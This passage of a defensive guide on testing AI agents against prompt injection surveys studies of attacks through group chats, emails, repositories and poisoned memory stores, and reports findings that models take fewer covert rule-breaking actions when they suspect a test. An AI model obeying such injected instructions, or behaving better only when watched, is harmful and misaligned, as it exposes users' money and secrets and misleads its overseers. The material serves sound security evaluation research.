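Defences may not carry over to another harness either. Nguyen and colleagues adapted two defences that check an agent's actions against a policy, Progent and one modelled on CaMeL, to the single shell tool in Mini-SWE-Agent. They tested each with five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the attack success rate was not clearly different from the undefended rate, and in the tenth it rose. The adapted versions had to interpret free-form shell commands, whereas the original Progent receives structured tool calls. The researchers limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, so these results aren't evidence against either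 design for agents whose tools have defined parameters.

### Live channels with test accounts

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested an agent with real communication channels. The agent, OpenClaw, can read email, join group chats and run commands. It ran on a rented server and had test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, as well as a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The personal files on the server were synthetic, and a script restored them before each run.

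The benchmark has 169 attacks with five goals: stealing wallet details, disabling the firewall, running an unknown script, forwarding a summary of private email, and transferring cryptocurrency. A language model judged the runs, and the researchers checked for real effects such as sent emails, wallet transactions, and firewall changes.

| Model | Group chat (15 attacks) | Email (50) | Local document (50) | Link to a code repository (4) | Web tutorial (50) | All attacks (169) |
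|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

Group-chat attacks worked every time, and Zhao and colleagues traced this at least partly to the code that prepares messages for the model. OpenClaw labels email and web pages as tool results, but it labels a message from anyone in a group chat as a user message, the same as the owner's own requests. A stranger who had never connected an account to the agent could therefore instruct it as if he were the owner.

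A mock chat tool could easily lose this detail by delivering group messages as tool results. If Claude Opus 4.6 then ignored the attacks in those messages, its overall attack success rate would fall from 10.7% to 1.8%, because 15 of the 18 successful attacks came through group chat. The tester would conclude that the agent was nearly safe, because the test had left out the fault in the harness.

However, Zhao and colleagues didn't run the same attacks in a simulator, so their results can't show how much difference the live channels made. A simulator that kept OpenClaw's own code for handling messages could have assigned the same roles without connecting to WhatsApp, so for this attack, using the real harness is more important than using a real chat service.

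The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Email, local documents and web tutorials account for 150 of the 169 attacks. If the five routes in the table had equal weight, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 would be about 30% instead of 10.7%. The researchers ran each attack only once. They chose ten of the wordings from 77 after pilot runs, which makes sense for an attacker but means that the rates don't describe the average wording.

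The live setup let the researchers confirm that attacks had real effects, but they had to limit the damage. The wallet held little money, and the attack on it tried to transfer only 0.0001 units of the currency. A larger payment might have triggered limits or checks that this one did not. The server's firewall also allowed all outgoing traffic. If it had allowed traffic only to approved addresses, the attack that fetched an unknown script might have failed, but one that used the agent's permitted email tool might still have worked.

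The researchers then added a filter for suspicious prompts and a policy that checks tool calls before they run. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this combination prevented every attack from achieving its goal. In 123 ordinary tasks, it blocked only 9 of 899 tool calls or sent them for human review. But the researchers had written seven of the policy's rules for the sensitive resources in this setup, including the wallet and the firewall, and they don't claim general protection.

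### Faults that NVIDIA's red team reports

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* offers evidence on whether the parts that mocks omit cause trouble outside research. The company's red team assessed a number of agents over six months. In the agents it managed to exploit, the team usually saw the same four faults: weak control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing network traffic, and secrets stored in plain text.

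These faults correspond closely to what mock tools leave out:

| Fault that NVIDIA reports | What a mock may leave out |
|---|---|
| Anyone on the internal network could use an agent that held one employee's credentials | The rules on who can start the agent, and the permissions it then has |
| The agent could run code, or write to settings files that another program would later load | Real execution, and the loading of configuration |
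| The agent could contact outside servers | Network restrictions |
| Tokens and keys were readable in files, command histories and environment variables | Credentials left on disk or in memory |

Irreversible effects are the only omission with no counterpart in NVIDIA's list, which covers the weaknesses that let an attacker in but not the damage that follows.

A test with a mock shell can easily miss attacks that depend on running code. NVIDIA explains that installing a software package can run code written by the package's author, so an ordinary request to install one may be enough to give an attacker control. A mock shell that only returns "installation complete" runs none of that code. On the live server used by Zhao and colleagues, links to malicious code repositories succeeded in all four attempts with four of the five models, and in two of four with Claude Opus 4.6. Four attempts per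 model are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that these attacks can work on a live server.

NVIDIA's experience also shows why adding network restrictions to a simulator isn't enough. Where an agent couldn't contact outside servers, the red team had to work through the agent itself. This was slower and less reliable, but the team could often persuade the agent to reveal secrets in the chat. The attacks on GitHub reviewers used a similar route. The runner blocked direct connections to outside servers, but the agent could still post the stolen token in its review. A simulator built on the assumption that a closed network keeps all data in would miss both attacks.

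This is NVIDIA's own account, and the company doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many had each fault. The list describes the agents NVIDIA managed to exploit, most of them connected to chat. One of the sandboxes the company recommends is its own product. The account supports the view that these parts of a system matter in practice, but it can't show how often a mock test would give the wrong answer.

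The kettle shop can look for all four faults without knowing how its model responds to attacks. It can message the agent from an account that should have no access, search the server for readable payment keys, and try to contact an outside address from the agent's machine. It can also check whether the agent's tools can run code or change files that other programs load. Thousands of runs with a mock refund tool could not reveal these faults.

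## Synthetic records and memory stores

The kettle shop could run its agent on the real platform, with real permissions, and still fill the database with invented orders. Invented records tend to be few, tidy and new. The records partly determine how the agent behaves and how well its defences work, so a test result may change when real records replace the invented ones.

### How invented records differ from real ones

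The number of records affects whether the agent reads the attack at all. If the test shop has five reviews of each kettle, the agent will almost certainly read the poisoned one. A real product may have 4,000 reviews, of which the tool returns ten. The test then overstates the danger from a single poisoned review, but it provides little evidence about the danger from a seller who posts hundreds.

Real records are also messier than synthetic ones, which can change how often a defence raises false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested detectors, small classifiers that screen tool results for injected instructions. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records cut the false alarm rate of one detector, PIGuard, from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed the share of injections it detected. Liu expects the absolute figures to differ in production because real tool results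 include web pages and long documents.

Invented data rarely contains duplicates because testers have no reason to create the same customer twice. In a real database, a customer may have two accounts with different cards. An agent may pick the wrong one, which can't happen in a test without duplicates. An attacker can also exploit the confusion by opening another account in the customer's name.

Real records also have a history. Liu planted injections in the product names of a simulated shop but left old orders with the names recorded at purchase, as a real shop would, so an agent that looks up last month's order never sees today's poisoned name. A simpler test database that stored each name only once would expose the agent to the attack through old orders as well as current product names. A lack of history can also make a defence look useless. In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) generated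 4,000 descriptions of screens that an agent might show its user and trained detectors to find the malicious ones. The timing of the screens was among the weakest clues, probably because most synthetic sessions contained only one to three screens.

A test can overstate or understate the risk if its agent's access rights differ from the production agent's. If the test agent can read every customer's orders but the production agent sees only those of the current customer, the test will report thefts that can't happen in production. If the test gives each customer a separate memory store but the production agent uses one store for all customers, the test will miss attacks by one customer on another.

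### The precedent from intrusion detection

Network security researchers have also faced this problem. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors, programs that look for attacks in network traffic, for the US defence research agency DARPA. It simulated ordinary traffic and inserted attacks. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that the laboratory had not shown that its simulated traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that matter for false alarms. Real networks carry a lot of malformed but harmless data, which a detector may mistake for an attack.

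In 2003, Mahoney and Chan described accidental clues they had found in the 1999 data. For example, a routine counter had values in some attack packets that never appeared in the simulated background traffic. A detector could score well by checking the counter, without learning anything about attacks. Uddin and Hajira reduce this risk by making each malicious screen from a benign one, so that both have the same background. They also repeat Sommer and Paxson's 2010 warning that detectors with excellent benchmark results often perform poorly in real use because ordinary traffic is messy and attackers adapt.

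### How a false memory takes effect

A review can lead the kettle agent to save a false note about a seller's refunds, but the note does harm only if four things happen. The agent must write the note to its memory store, and the note must stay there even if the system later merges or deletes entries. When another customer asks for a refund, the system must retrieve the note, which usually means the note must be among the few entries that seem most relevant. The model must then act on it.

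Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured writing, retrieval and use separately. Their attacker hides instructions in a document so that the assistant saves a false memory about its user. Ignoring losses in storage, the chance that the attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved).

Testing the steps of an attack separately can give a very different impression from testing the whole attack. In one part of the study, which used false memories about actions such as where to send files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the memories and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 67%. When a false memory was already in the store and the user made a related request, the system retrieved it about 95% of the time for either model. Claude then acted on it in 60% of tests and Gemini in 89%. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated success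 rate for the whole attack of about 4% for Claude and 57% for Gemini.

A tester who wrote the false memory into the store by hand would skip the step where the two models differ most, which is saving it. Claude would then look about two-thirds as vulnerable as Gemini, although the whole attack is about fifteen times as likely to succeed against Gemini. Pulipaka and colleagues had good reason to test retrieval and use with memories already in place, because Claude saved too few false memories to give a reliable estimate of what happens afterwards. But results from a store seeded this way apply only to attacks in which the model has already saved the false memory.

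The writing step also depends on which part of the system saves memories. Some assistants call a memory tool themselves, while others rely on a separate model, or memory manager, that reads the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the second design. Their manager received the user's request and the assistant's reply but not the poisoned document, so it could save the false claim only if the claim appeared in the reply. They ran the same conversations through five managers, and the share of false memories saved ranged from 24.3% to 63.8%. Their main experiments used the manager with the highest rate, so those results probably overstate the risk for systems with more selective managers.

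### What an empty store does to the result

Retrieval commonly returns a fixed number of entries, which therefore compete for places. In an empty store, the attacker's entries have no competition.

MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, needs only the access of an ordinary user. The attacker sends queries that lead the agent to save misleading records in a memory store that its users share. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites reported success rates of over 95% for getting the records in and over 70% for the attack itself on most data sets. It describes the test conditions as idealised, with little in the store beforehand.

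Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients, where the attacker tries to make the agent return another patient's data. They then added six legitimate memories, four of them general health queries and two about the patient under attack.

| Legitimate memories | Attacker's queries | Entries retrieved | Attack success rate, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success rate, Llama-3.1-8B |
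|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate entries in the agent's memory were enough to stop most of the attacks. The agent ranked memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Legitimate queries about the same patient were closer to the doctor's later question than the attacker's entries were, because the attacker's entries also contained the other patient's number and a false explanation. Doubling the number of attacker queries didn't help the attacker, because the extra entries ranked just as low.

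Some of the attacks succeeded again when more entries were retrieved. With six legitimate entries and four from the attacker, retrieving ten returns the whole store, so the ranking no longer protects the patient from the attacker's entries. Even then, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 38% of the time instead of 62%, presumably because the model also received correct examples.

A large memory store protects a patient only if it holds something more relevant to the question than the attacker's entry. Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be much harder in a hospital with millions of records, but a million memories about other patients may not help. The experiment also used only one pair of patients and one question. It tested 50 wordings of the attack, but some results must come from a different number of runs, because the 7% in the table is rounded from 6.67%, which isn't a whole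 number of attacks out of 50.

Results for Llama also show why the steps need separate measurements. Its reported injection rate stayed near 100% after its attack success rate had fallen to zero. Sunil and colleagues say this is because the poisoned entries entered the store but rarely influenced the answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the injection rate fell from 100% to 27%, which they attribute to poor retrieval. The injection rate therefore seems to measure writing to the store for Llama and retrieval from it for GPT-4o-mini.

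Pulipaka and colleagues found much less protection from existing memories. For most models, these memories made little difference to how often the assistant saved a false one. With one model and an external manager, they coincided with a rise in that rate from 19% to 39%. This finding is compatible with the hospital result for GPT-4o-mini, where the protection came from retrieval. But when Pulipaka and colleagues placed the false memory in a store of 40 to 60 entries, the system still retrieved it among the top five in at least 90% of cases for related questions about preferences and beliefs.

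The difference may have several causes. Pulipaka and colleagues ranked entries by meaning, not spelling, and their attacker can rephrase a false memory to resemble likely questions. Their benign memories came from a separate collection, so they may rarely have outranked the false ones. That could also explain why false memories about actions reached the top five in 98% to 99% of cases even when the request was unrelated. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between requests for agents and instructions about actions. If the collection contained few such instructions, the false one would rank high for almost any request. A shop whose memory store is full of genuine notes about refunds and emails might get a lower rate.

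*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) presents the MPBench benchmark and reports that agents are more exploitable when they are designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively. This is consistent with the differences between memory managers and the effect of retrieving more entries. A test with more cautious memory settings than production could therefore make the production agent look safer than it is.

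### Who may write, and whether the source label survives

The fall from 62% to 7% comes from one data set and would change with the question or the ranking method. Regardless of these details, all staff share the hospital agent's memory, so anything one person gets it to save can reach another person's answers. The kettle shop can find out whether the same is true of its own agent by checking who may write to the store and who may read from it.

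Another design question is whether each memory entry keeps a label for its source. Suppose a monitor withdraws the email tool after the agent opens a seller's review. If the agent saves a claim from that review as an ordinary note with no source label, the monitor won't withdraw the tool when the agent reads the note a week later.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found this fault when they tested FIDES, a defence that labels untrusted data and restricts what the agent can do with it. FIDES lost the label between sessions in 101 of 110 test pairs, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Storing the label with the text and enforcing it on retrieval blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. These results apply to their test set, but any store that drops the label leaves a later monitor without the information it needs. A tester can check for the fault by saving a labelled entry, starting a new session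 and reading the entry back.

A defence that judges an entry's content is harder to assess. Sunil and colleagues gave each proposed memory a trust score and saved only those that scored well. With GPT-4o-mini, their defence rejected all 23 proposed entries, so no entries, poisoned or useful, entered the store. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them malicious. All 82 had a perfect trust score, so raising the threshold would not have separated the malicious entries from the rest.

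Part of that score came from comparing the agent's answers with the correct ones in the data set. A production agent wouldn't have those correct answers, because nobody would ask it for information they had already verified. The defence failed with Gemini even with this extra help.

### Attacks that act in a later session

A test that ends when the agent finishes the user's task can't measure harm that begins with a later request. If the kettle agent reads the poisoned review, saves the false note and issues the correct refund, the run passes every check.

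*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,896 cases for comparing immediate and delayed attacks. In the delayed cases, the agent meets the hostile content during one request, and a later harmless request triggers it. The content can survive in the conversation, in a memory store or in a skill (reusable instructions the agent keeps for similar tasks). A language model simulated the tools, and fixed rules checked the order and arguments of the agent's tool calls.

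| Kind of attack | Immediate | Through the memory store | Through a saved skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction waits for a later request | 8.8% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| A planted instruction makes the agent ask the user for missing details | 0.5% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information corrupts an action the user requests | 14.1% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

These are averages over seven models. The attack wording was fixed for each kind of attack and each storage location, so some of the difference between columns may come from better wording rather than the delay. The middle row still shows that an attacker who lacks a necessary detail, such as an account number, can have the agent ask the user for it later, which an immediate test would be unlikely to find.

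Delay can also change which model looks safer. With planted instructions, the immediate attack succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17.9% of the time against DeepSeek-R1. The delayed attack, through a saved skill, succeeded 92.6% of the time against Gemini and 57.4% of the time against DeepSeek. If the shop's agent saves skills, choosing between these models on the immediate test alone would be a mistake.

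In many runs that the oracle counted as failures, the agent had still written to its memory store. When agents with a memory store encountered planted instructions, they wrote to the store in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4%. Li and colleagues took cases where two models had saved the attack without acting on it, then sent another harmless request in a new session. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the share of saved instructions that eventually worked rose from 41.0% to 85.6%.

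Some increase was inevitable because the attack had a second chance. If each attempt independently had a 41% chance, two attempts would succeed at least once 65% of the time. The rise beyond 65% suggests that the new session made the attack easier. For saved skills, however, the share rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%, while two independent attempts would have given 47%. Most of the skills that failed once seem to have been unlikely to work at all. The tester can't tell these possibilities apart without continuing after the first failure.

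The later request also has to be related to the planted memory. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories about preferences and beliefs affected the answer in at most 6% of unrelated conversations, even when the memory was in the model's context. In related conversations, they affected the answer 42% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. If the shop plants a false note about refunds and then asks only about delivery times, it will probably see no effect.

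Li and colleagues repeated the delayed attacks in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working file, database and web tools. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2, so delayed attacks don't depend on simulated tools. The tasks and business data were still synthetic, and in one group of attacks the user always cooperated when the agent asked for missing details.

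Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites of three assistants. Each assistant saved the false memory in at least 22 of 25 attempts. This is good evidence that the weakness exists in deployed products, but it doesn't show how often the weakness occurs, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked and checked only whether the assistant saved the memory.

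### A poisoned entry that looks like a faulty model

When the false note causes a wrong refund, the customer's request is harmless and the seller's review may be weeks old. A tester who looks only at that session could easily conclude that the model made a mistake.

Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. They studied three agents that prepare reports for a company and share a document store. An attacker uploads a document that looks like an official policy and says reports should include certain customer identifiers, which the company's actual rules forbid. The agents retrieve it as guidance and include the identifiers. The document also got past a classifier trained to detect memory poisoning in 65 of 70 cases.

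The researchers then ran an automated method for tracing failures on 64 cases in which the document had caused harm. It identified the model as the cause in all 64. This doesn't show that the method can recognise a faulty model, because every case had the same kind of cause and a rule that always named the model would have produced the same result.

They also argue formally that, for any session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could have produced identical logs. An audit of behaviour alone therefore can't identify the cause. The argument is less decisive when the logs record which entries the agent retrieved, because an auditor can inspect those entries. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent cited the injected document as its authority in its reasoning. Someone who looked up the citation would have found that document, but might have taken it for a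 genuine policy.

Retraining the model would not solve the problem, because the document would still be in the store. A better test is to remove a suspected entry and repeat the task. Ahad and colleagues identified the responsible entry this way in 87.5% of cases, with no false alarms in their test. This method will work less well if the attacker planted several entries that each cause the same harm, since removing one would leave the others in place.

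A leftover entry also distorts comparisons between clean and attacked runs. Suppose the kettle agent makes 5 wrong refunds in 100 clean runs with a fresh store and 50 in 100 attacked runs, so the attack's effect is 45 percentage points. If the testers run the attacked tasks first and keep the same store, old notes may raise the wrong refunds in the clean runs to 30. The apparent effect then falls to 20 points, and the model's own error rate looks six times too high. Restoring a snapshot of the store before every run prevents this, but clearing the conversation does not.

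### Detectors tested on different synthetic data

A defence that works in one synthetic environment can also fail in another. Liu ran fifteen detectors on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and answers about code. Liu generated the tool results without a language model, by replaying the benchmark's correct tool calls once in a clean environment and once with injections, then labelled any result that differed between the two runs as injected.

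To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 1% of benign inputs. The share of injections detected then varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A team would choose Prismor over Sheltron if it tested only on AgentDojo, and Sheltron if it tested only on τ-bench. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For detection on the two agent benchmarks, it was 0.28, a value that could easily arise by chance with so few detectors.

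Liu's explanation is that detectors work best on inputs that look like their training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, some with attacks and some without. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts, not inside tool results. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the planted attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the attack text gave it no advantage when that text appeared inside tool results. Horizon-Labs, which performed best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on other examples of instructions hidden in documents and tool results. These comparisons don't isolate one cause, because the benchmarks differ in their records, attacks and formats.

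False alarms were more consistent. At their normal thresholds, detectors that often flagged benign results on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too, with a Kendall's τ of 0.67. That figure measures only how similarly the detectors ranked, and the rates themselves could change greatly. Prismor flagged 6.5% of benign results on AgentDojo and 46.2% on τ-bench. The shop could use AgentDojo to rule out detectors that are likely to raise many false alarms, but it would need its own tool results to find out how many customers a detector would inconvenience.

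The share of tasks with a false alarm can be much higher than the share of benign results flagged, because one task needs several tool calls. On AgentDojo, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of benign results, but 59.8% of tasks had at least one benign result flagged. One flagged result only confirmed that a password had been updated. If the kettle shop stopped the agent after every alarm, a detector like this would interrupt more than half of its customers' requests.

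The threshold may not carry over to production. Liu set it separately on each benchmark to give a 1% false-alarm rate, using the same benign data as in the evaluation. A shop has to set its threshold before next month's orders arrive, so its false-alarm rate may drift from 1%. The attacks were also fixed in advance. An attacker who adapts to the detector would probably lower the detection rates, while the results on benign data would stay the same.

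### Models that recognise a test

Artificial records may also affect the model directly by revealing that it is in a test. Customers with obviously made-up names, a database with no history or a suspiciously convenient password could each reveal this. Researchers call a model's ability to notice such signs evaluation awareness.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Both models and people found tests easier to recognise in transcripts of agents at work, which is the case that matters for the shop.

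A model can suspect that it is being tested without being asked, though being able to recognize a test when asked doesn't guarantee that it will. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report published with the model, says that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. The true share could be higher, because this counts only suspicions that the model put into words.

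Evidence also suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were in a test, and more when they believed they weren't. In Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some cases when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness.

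These studies mostly concern a model's own misconduct, not its response to injected instructions, so the kettle shop can't use them to estimate how far its attack success rate might be wrong. A model that recognises a test might be unusually suspicious of a seller's review, which would make the measured rate too low. It might also obey an instruction because it assumes nothing real is at stake, which would make the rate too high. More realistic records may reduce the effect, but the shop can't confirm that it has disappeared just because the model stops mentioning tests.

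The monitor checks every proposed refund against the shop's rule forbidding refunds to a different card, whether or not the model suspects it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may propose fewer forbidden refunds, which is another reason to test the monitor with scripted calls.

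## How much a pass or a failure proves

Suppose the kettle shop's testers send 500 scripted refund calls to the monitor, and it lets through one that pays a card the customer never used. That failure disproves the claim that the monitor always blocks such refunds, but 500 passes would not have proved the claim.

A failed test counts against the configuration the testers ran, provided the failure was real. The oracle that scored the test may have misread a payment record, or somebody may have left the monitor switched off. Running the same call again with the same code and settings usually settles this. A deterministic monitor will repeat its mistake, but a violation that depends on the model may take several reruns to reappear, so one passing rerun doesn't mean the first result was an error.

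Passes prove an invariant only when they cover every case. If the shop's refund function depends on three yes-or-no facts (whether the card matches, whether the amount exceeds £100 and whether staff approved), testers can run all eight combinations. But the function first has to derive those facts from the text and numbers the agent sent, and testers can't try every possible input to that step. When the tests leave cases out, passes can only make it more likely that the invariant holds, sometimes by a lot and sometimes hardly at all.

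### What zero failures rule out

Let p be the true probability that a run ends in a forbidden refund. If the runs are independent, the probability that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

After 500 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. This estimate comes from the statistical rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean runs.

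In the single-author preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how tightly clean test runs limit an AI model's failure rate. At 95% confidence, zero failures in 520 independent prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 gives 0.14%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Passes are therefore strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

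A rate of 0.6% may still be too high. If 10,000 of the shop's requests a month expose the agent to a poisoned review, that rate allows up to 60 wrong refunds a month. The bound also applies only to the mix of requests and attacks that the testers sampled. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no limit on the production rate unless something links that mix to the one in production. Otherwise, every failure could come from a kind of request that the test almost never includes, and attackers will look for that kind of request.

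### Why 500 runs may count as ten

The rule of three assumes n independent runs, and repeats of one scenario are seldom independent. Suppose the shop's 500 runs consist of ten poisoned reviews, each tested 50 times. If each review either always works or never does, depending on its wording, then 49 of its 50 runs add no information. The shop then has ten independent results, and its upper bound is 26%.

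Repeated runs of a scenario usually fall between fully independent and fully redundant. Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 500 runs are worth about 85 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 3.5%. Kaur warns that using this reduced number in the formula for independent runs gives only an approximation. But ignoring the correlation certainly makes the upper bound too low, because at a given failure rate, correlated runs are more likely to show no failures at all.

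A clean result also can't show how large ρ, the correlation between runs, is, because there are no failures to compare. The shop would have to estimate ρ from runs without the defence, where some attacks succeed, and assume that runs with the defence are about as correlated.

Kaur finds a related ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tried 328 prompts and reported that four produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can cause harm. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so nobody else can calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user experiences. The shop should also report whether it counted reviews or runs.

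Repeating an identical call to a deterministic monitor gives the same result, so the strength of a test depends on how many distinct attack variants the testers try. The strictest monitor that Aljumaily and colleagues tested let through one of their 33 variants. A tester who had picked ten of the 33 at random would have had a 70% chance of missing it, however many times she ran each one. Even this figure assumes that the 33 variants can expose the flaw. Testing two variants that exercise the same line of code may also add little to testing one, so a small set that covers every check in the code can be better evidence than a large set of paraphrases.

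### What happens when the attacker tries again

An attacker who fails today can post another review tomorrow. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The shop's 500 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.6% per attempt, so they can't rule out a 45% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

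Independence between attempts matters here too. If the 1% means that one attack in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, repeating a failed attack will never succeed, and the attacker has to try different ones.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of repeated attacks that the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published in January 2025. The institute ran the tests on AgentDojo, for which it had built an extended version called *agentdojo inspect*. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the institute repeated its attacks, according to a summary by the AI developer tools company Weights & Biases. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, two attempts would have given 82% and three would have given 92%. Unless the institute tried each attack only twice, the smaller rise suggests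 that the attacks almost never worked on some tasks and worked early on others. The shop therefore has to repeat the attacks on each task and count the successes, because it can't calculate the effect of persistence from an average rate.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

The upper bound describes which failure rates remain plausible. Kaur asks a different question, namely how far a clean result should move somebody who is unsure whether a system is safe. Suppose the shop wants to decide between two hypotheses. Either its agent is risky, with a failure rate p_risky, or it is acceptable, with a lower rate p_safe. A clean result has probability (1 − p_risky)^n in the first case and (1 − p_safe)^n in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

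Λ = [(1 − p_risky) / (1 − p_safe)]^n.

The new odds that the agent is risky are the old odds multiplied by Λ. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence that the agent is safe.

If a risky agent fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, passing all 520 prompts gives a Λ of 0.77. Someone who thought the agent equally likely to be risky or acceptable would lower the probability that it is risky only from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives a Λ of about 0.07 and lowers that probability from 50% to 7%, because a risky agent would be expected to fail about five times.

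By the same reasoning, a failure can be evidence that an agent is acceptable. If a risky agent fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, a single failure in 520 prompts favors the acceptable agent, because the risky one would be expected to fail far more often. That failure still refutes the claim that the agent never fails. A shop that sees one wrong refund in 520 runs may have good reason to believe that its model is fairly reliable, but it still has to find the gap in its monitor that let the refund through.

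Kaur extends the formula to tests in which a skilled person or program attacks the system in a campaign, learning from each attempt. Let q_risky be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a risky system and q_safe the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all fail, then

Λ = [(1 − q_risky) / (1 − q_safe)]^n.

Suppose an attack campaign succeeds with probability 0.9 against a risky system (q_risky) and 0.1 against a safe one (q_safe). A failed campaign is then one-ninth as likely if the system is risky as if it is safe (0.1/0.9), so one failure lowers an even chance that the system is risky to 10%. Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the system is risky, so one failed campaign provides 3.17 bits. If fixed prompts succeed 0.1% of the time against a risky system and 0.05% of the time against a safe one,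 about 4,400 clean results would be needed to provide as much evidence.

A campaign that succeeds nearly as often against acceptable systems as against unacceptable ones provides much less evidence. If the success rates are 0.85 and 0.9 respectively, five failed campaigns together provide 2.92 bits, which is less than one failed campaign in the previous example. If both rates are 0.9, they provide none. A test's informativeness therefore depends on how much its results differ between acceptable and unacceptable systems, and a high attack success rate alone isn't enough.

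These rates are illustrative, and Kaur didn't measure them for any real campaign. The formula also assumes that the campaigns are independent. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run one campaign. A second campaign needs a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Two teams working from the same published list of attacks will probably miss the same flaws, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence.

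The shop can estimate q_risky with a positive control. It plants a known flaw in a copy of its agent, for example by removing the check on the refund card, and counts how often the campaign finds it. This estimate is probably too high, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would also distort the estimate. Estimating q_safe is harder for a claim about rates, because nobody can be certain which systems are acceptable. It is easier for an invariant claim, where q_safe is close to zero because a system that never pays a wrong card can be marked as failing only through an oracle error.

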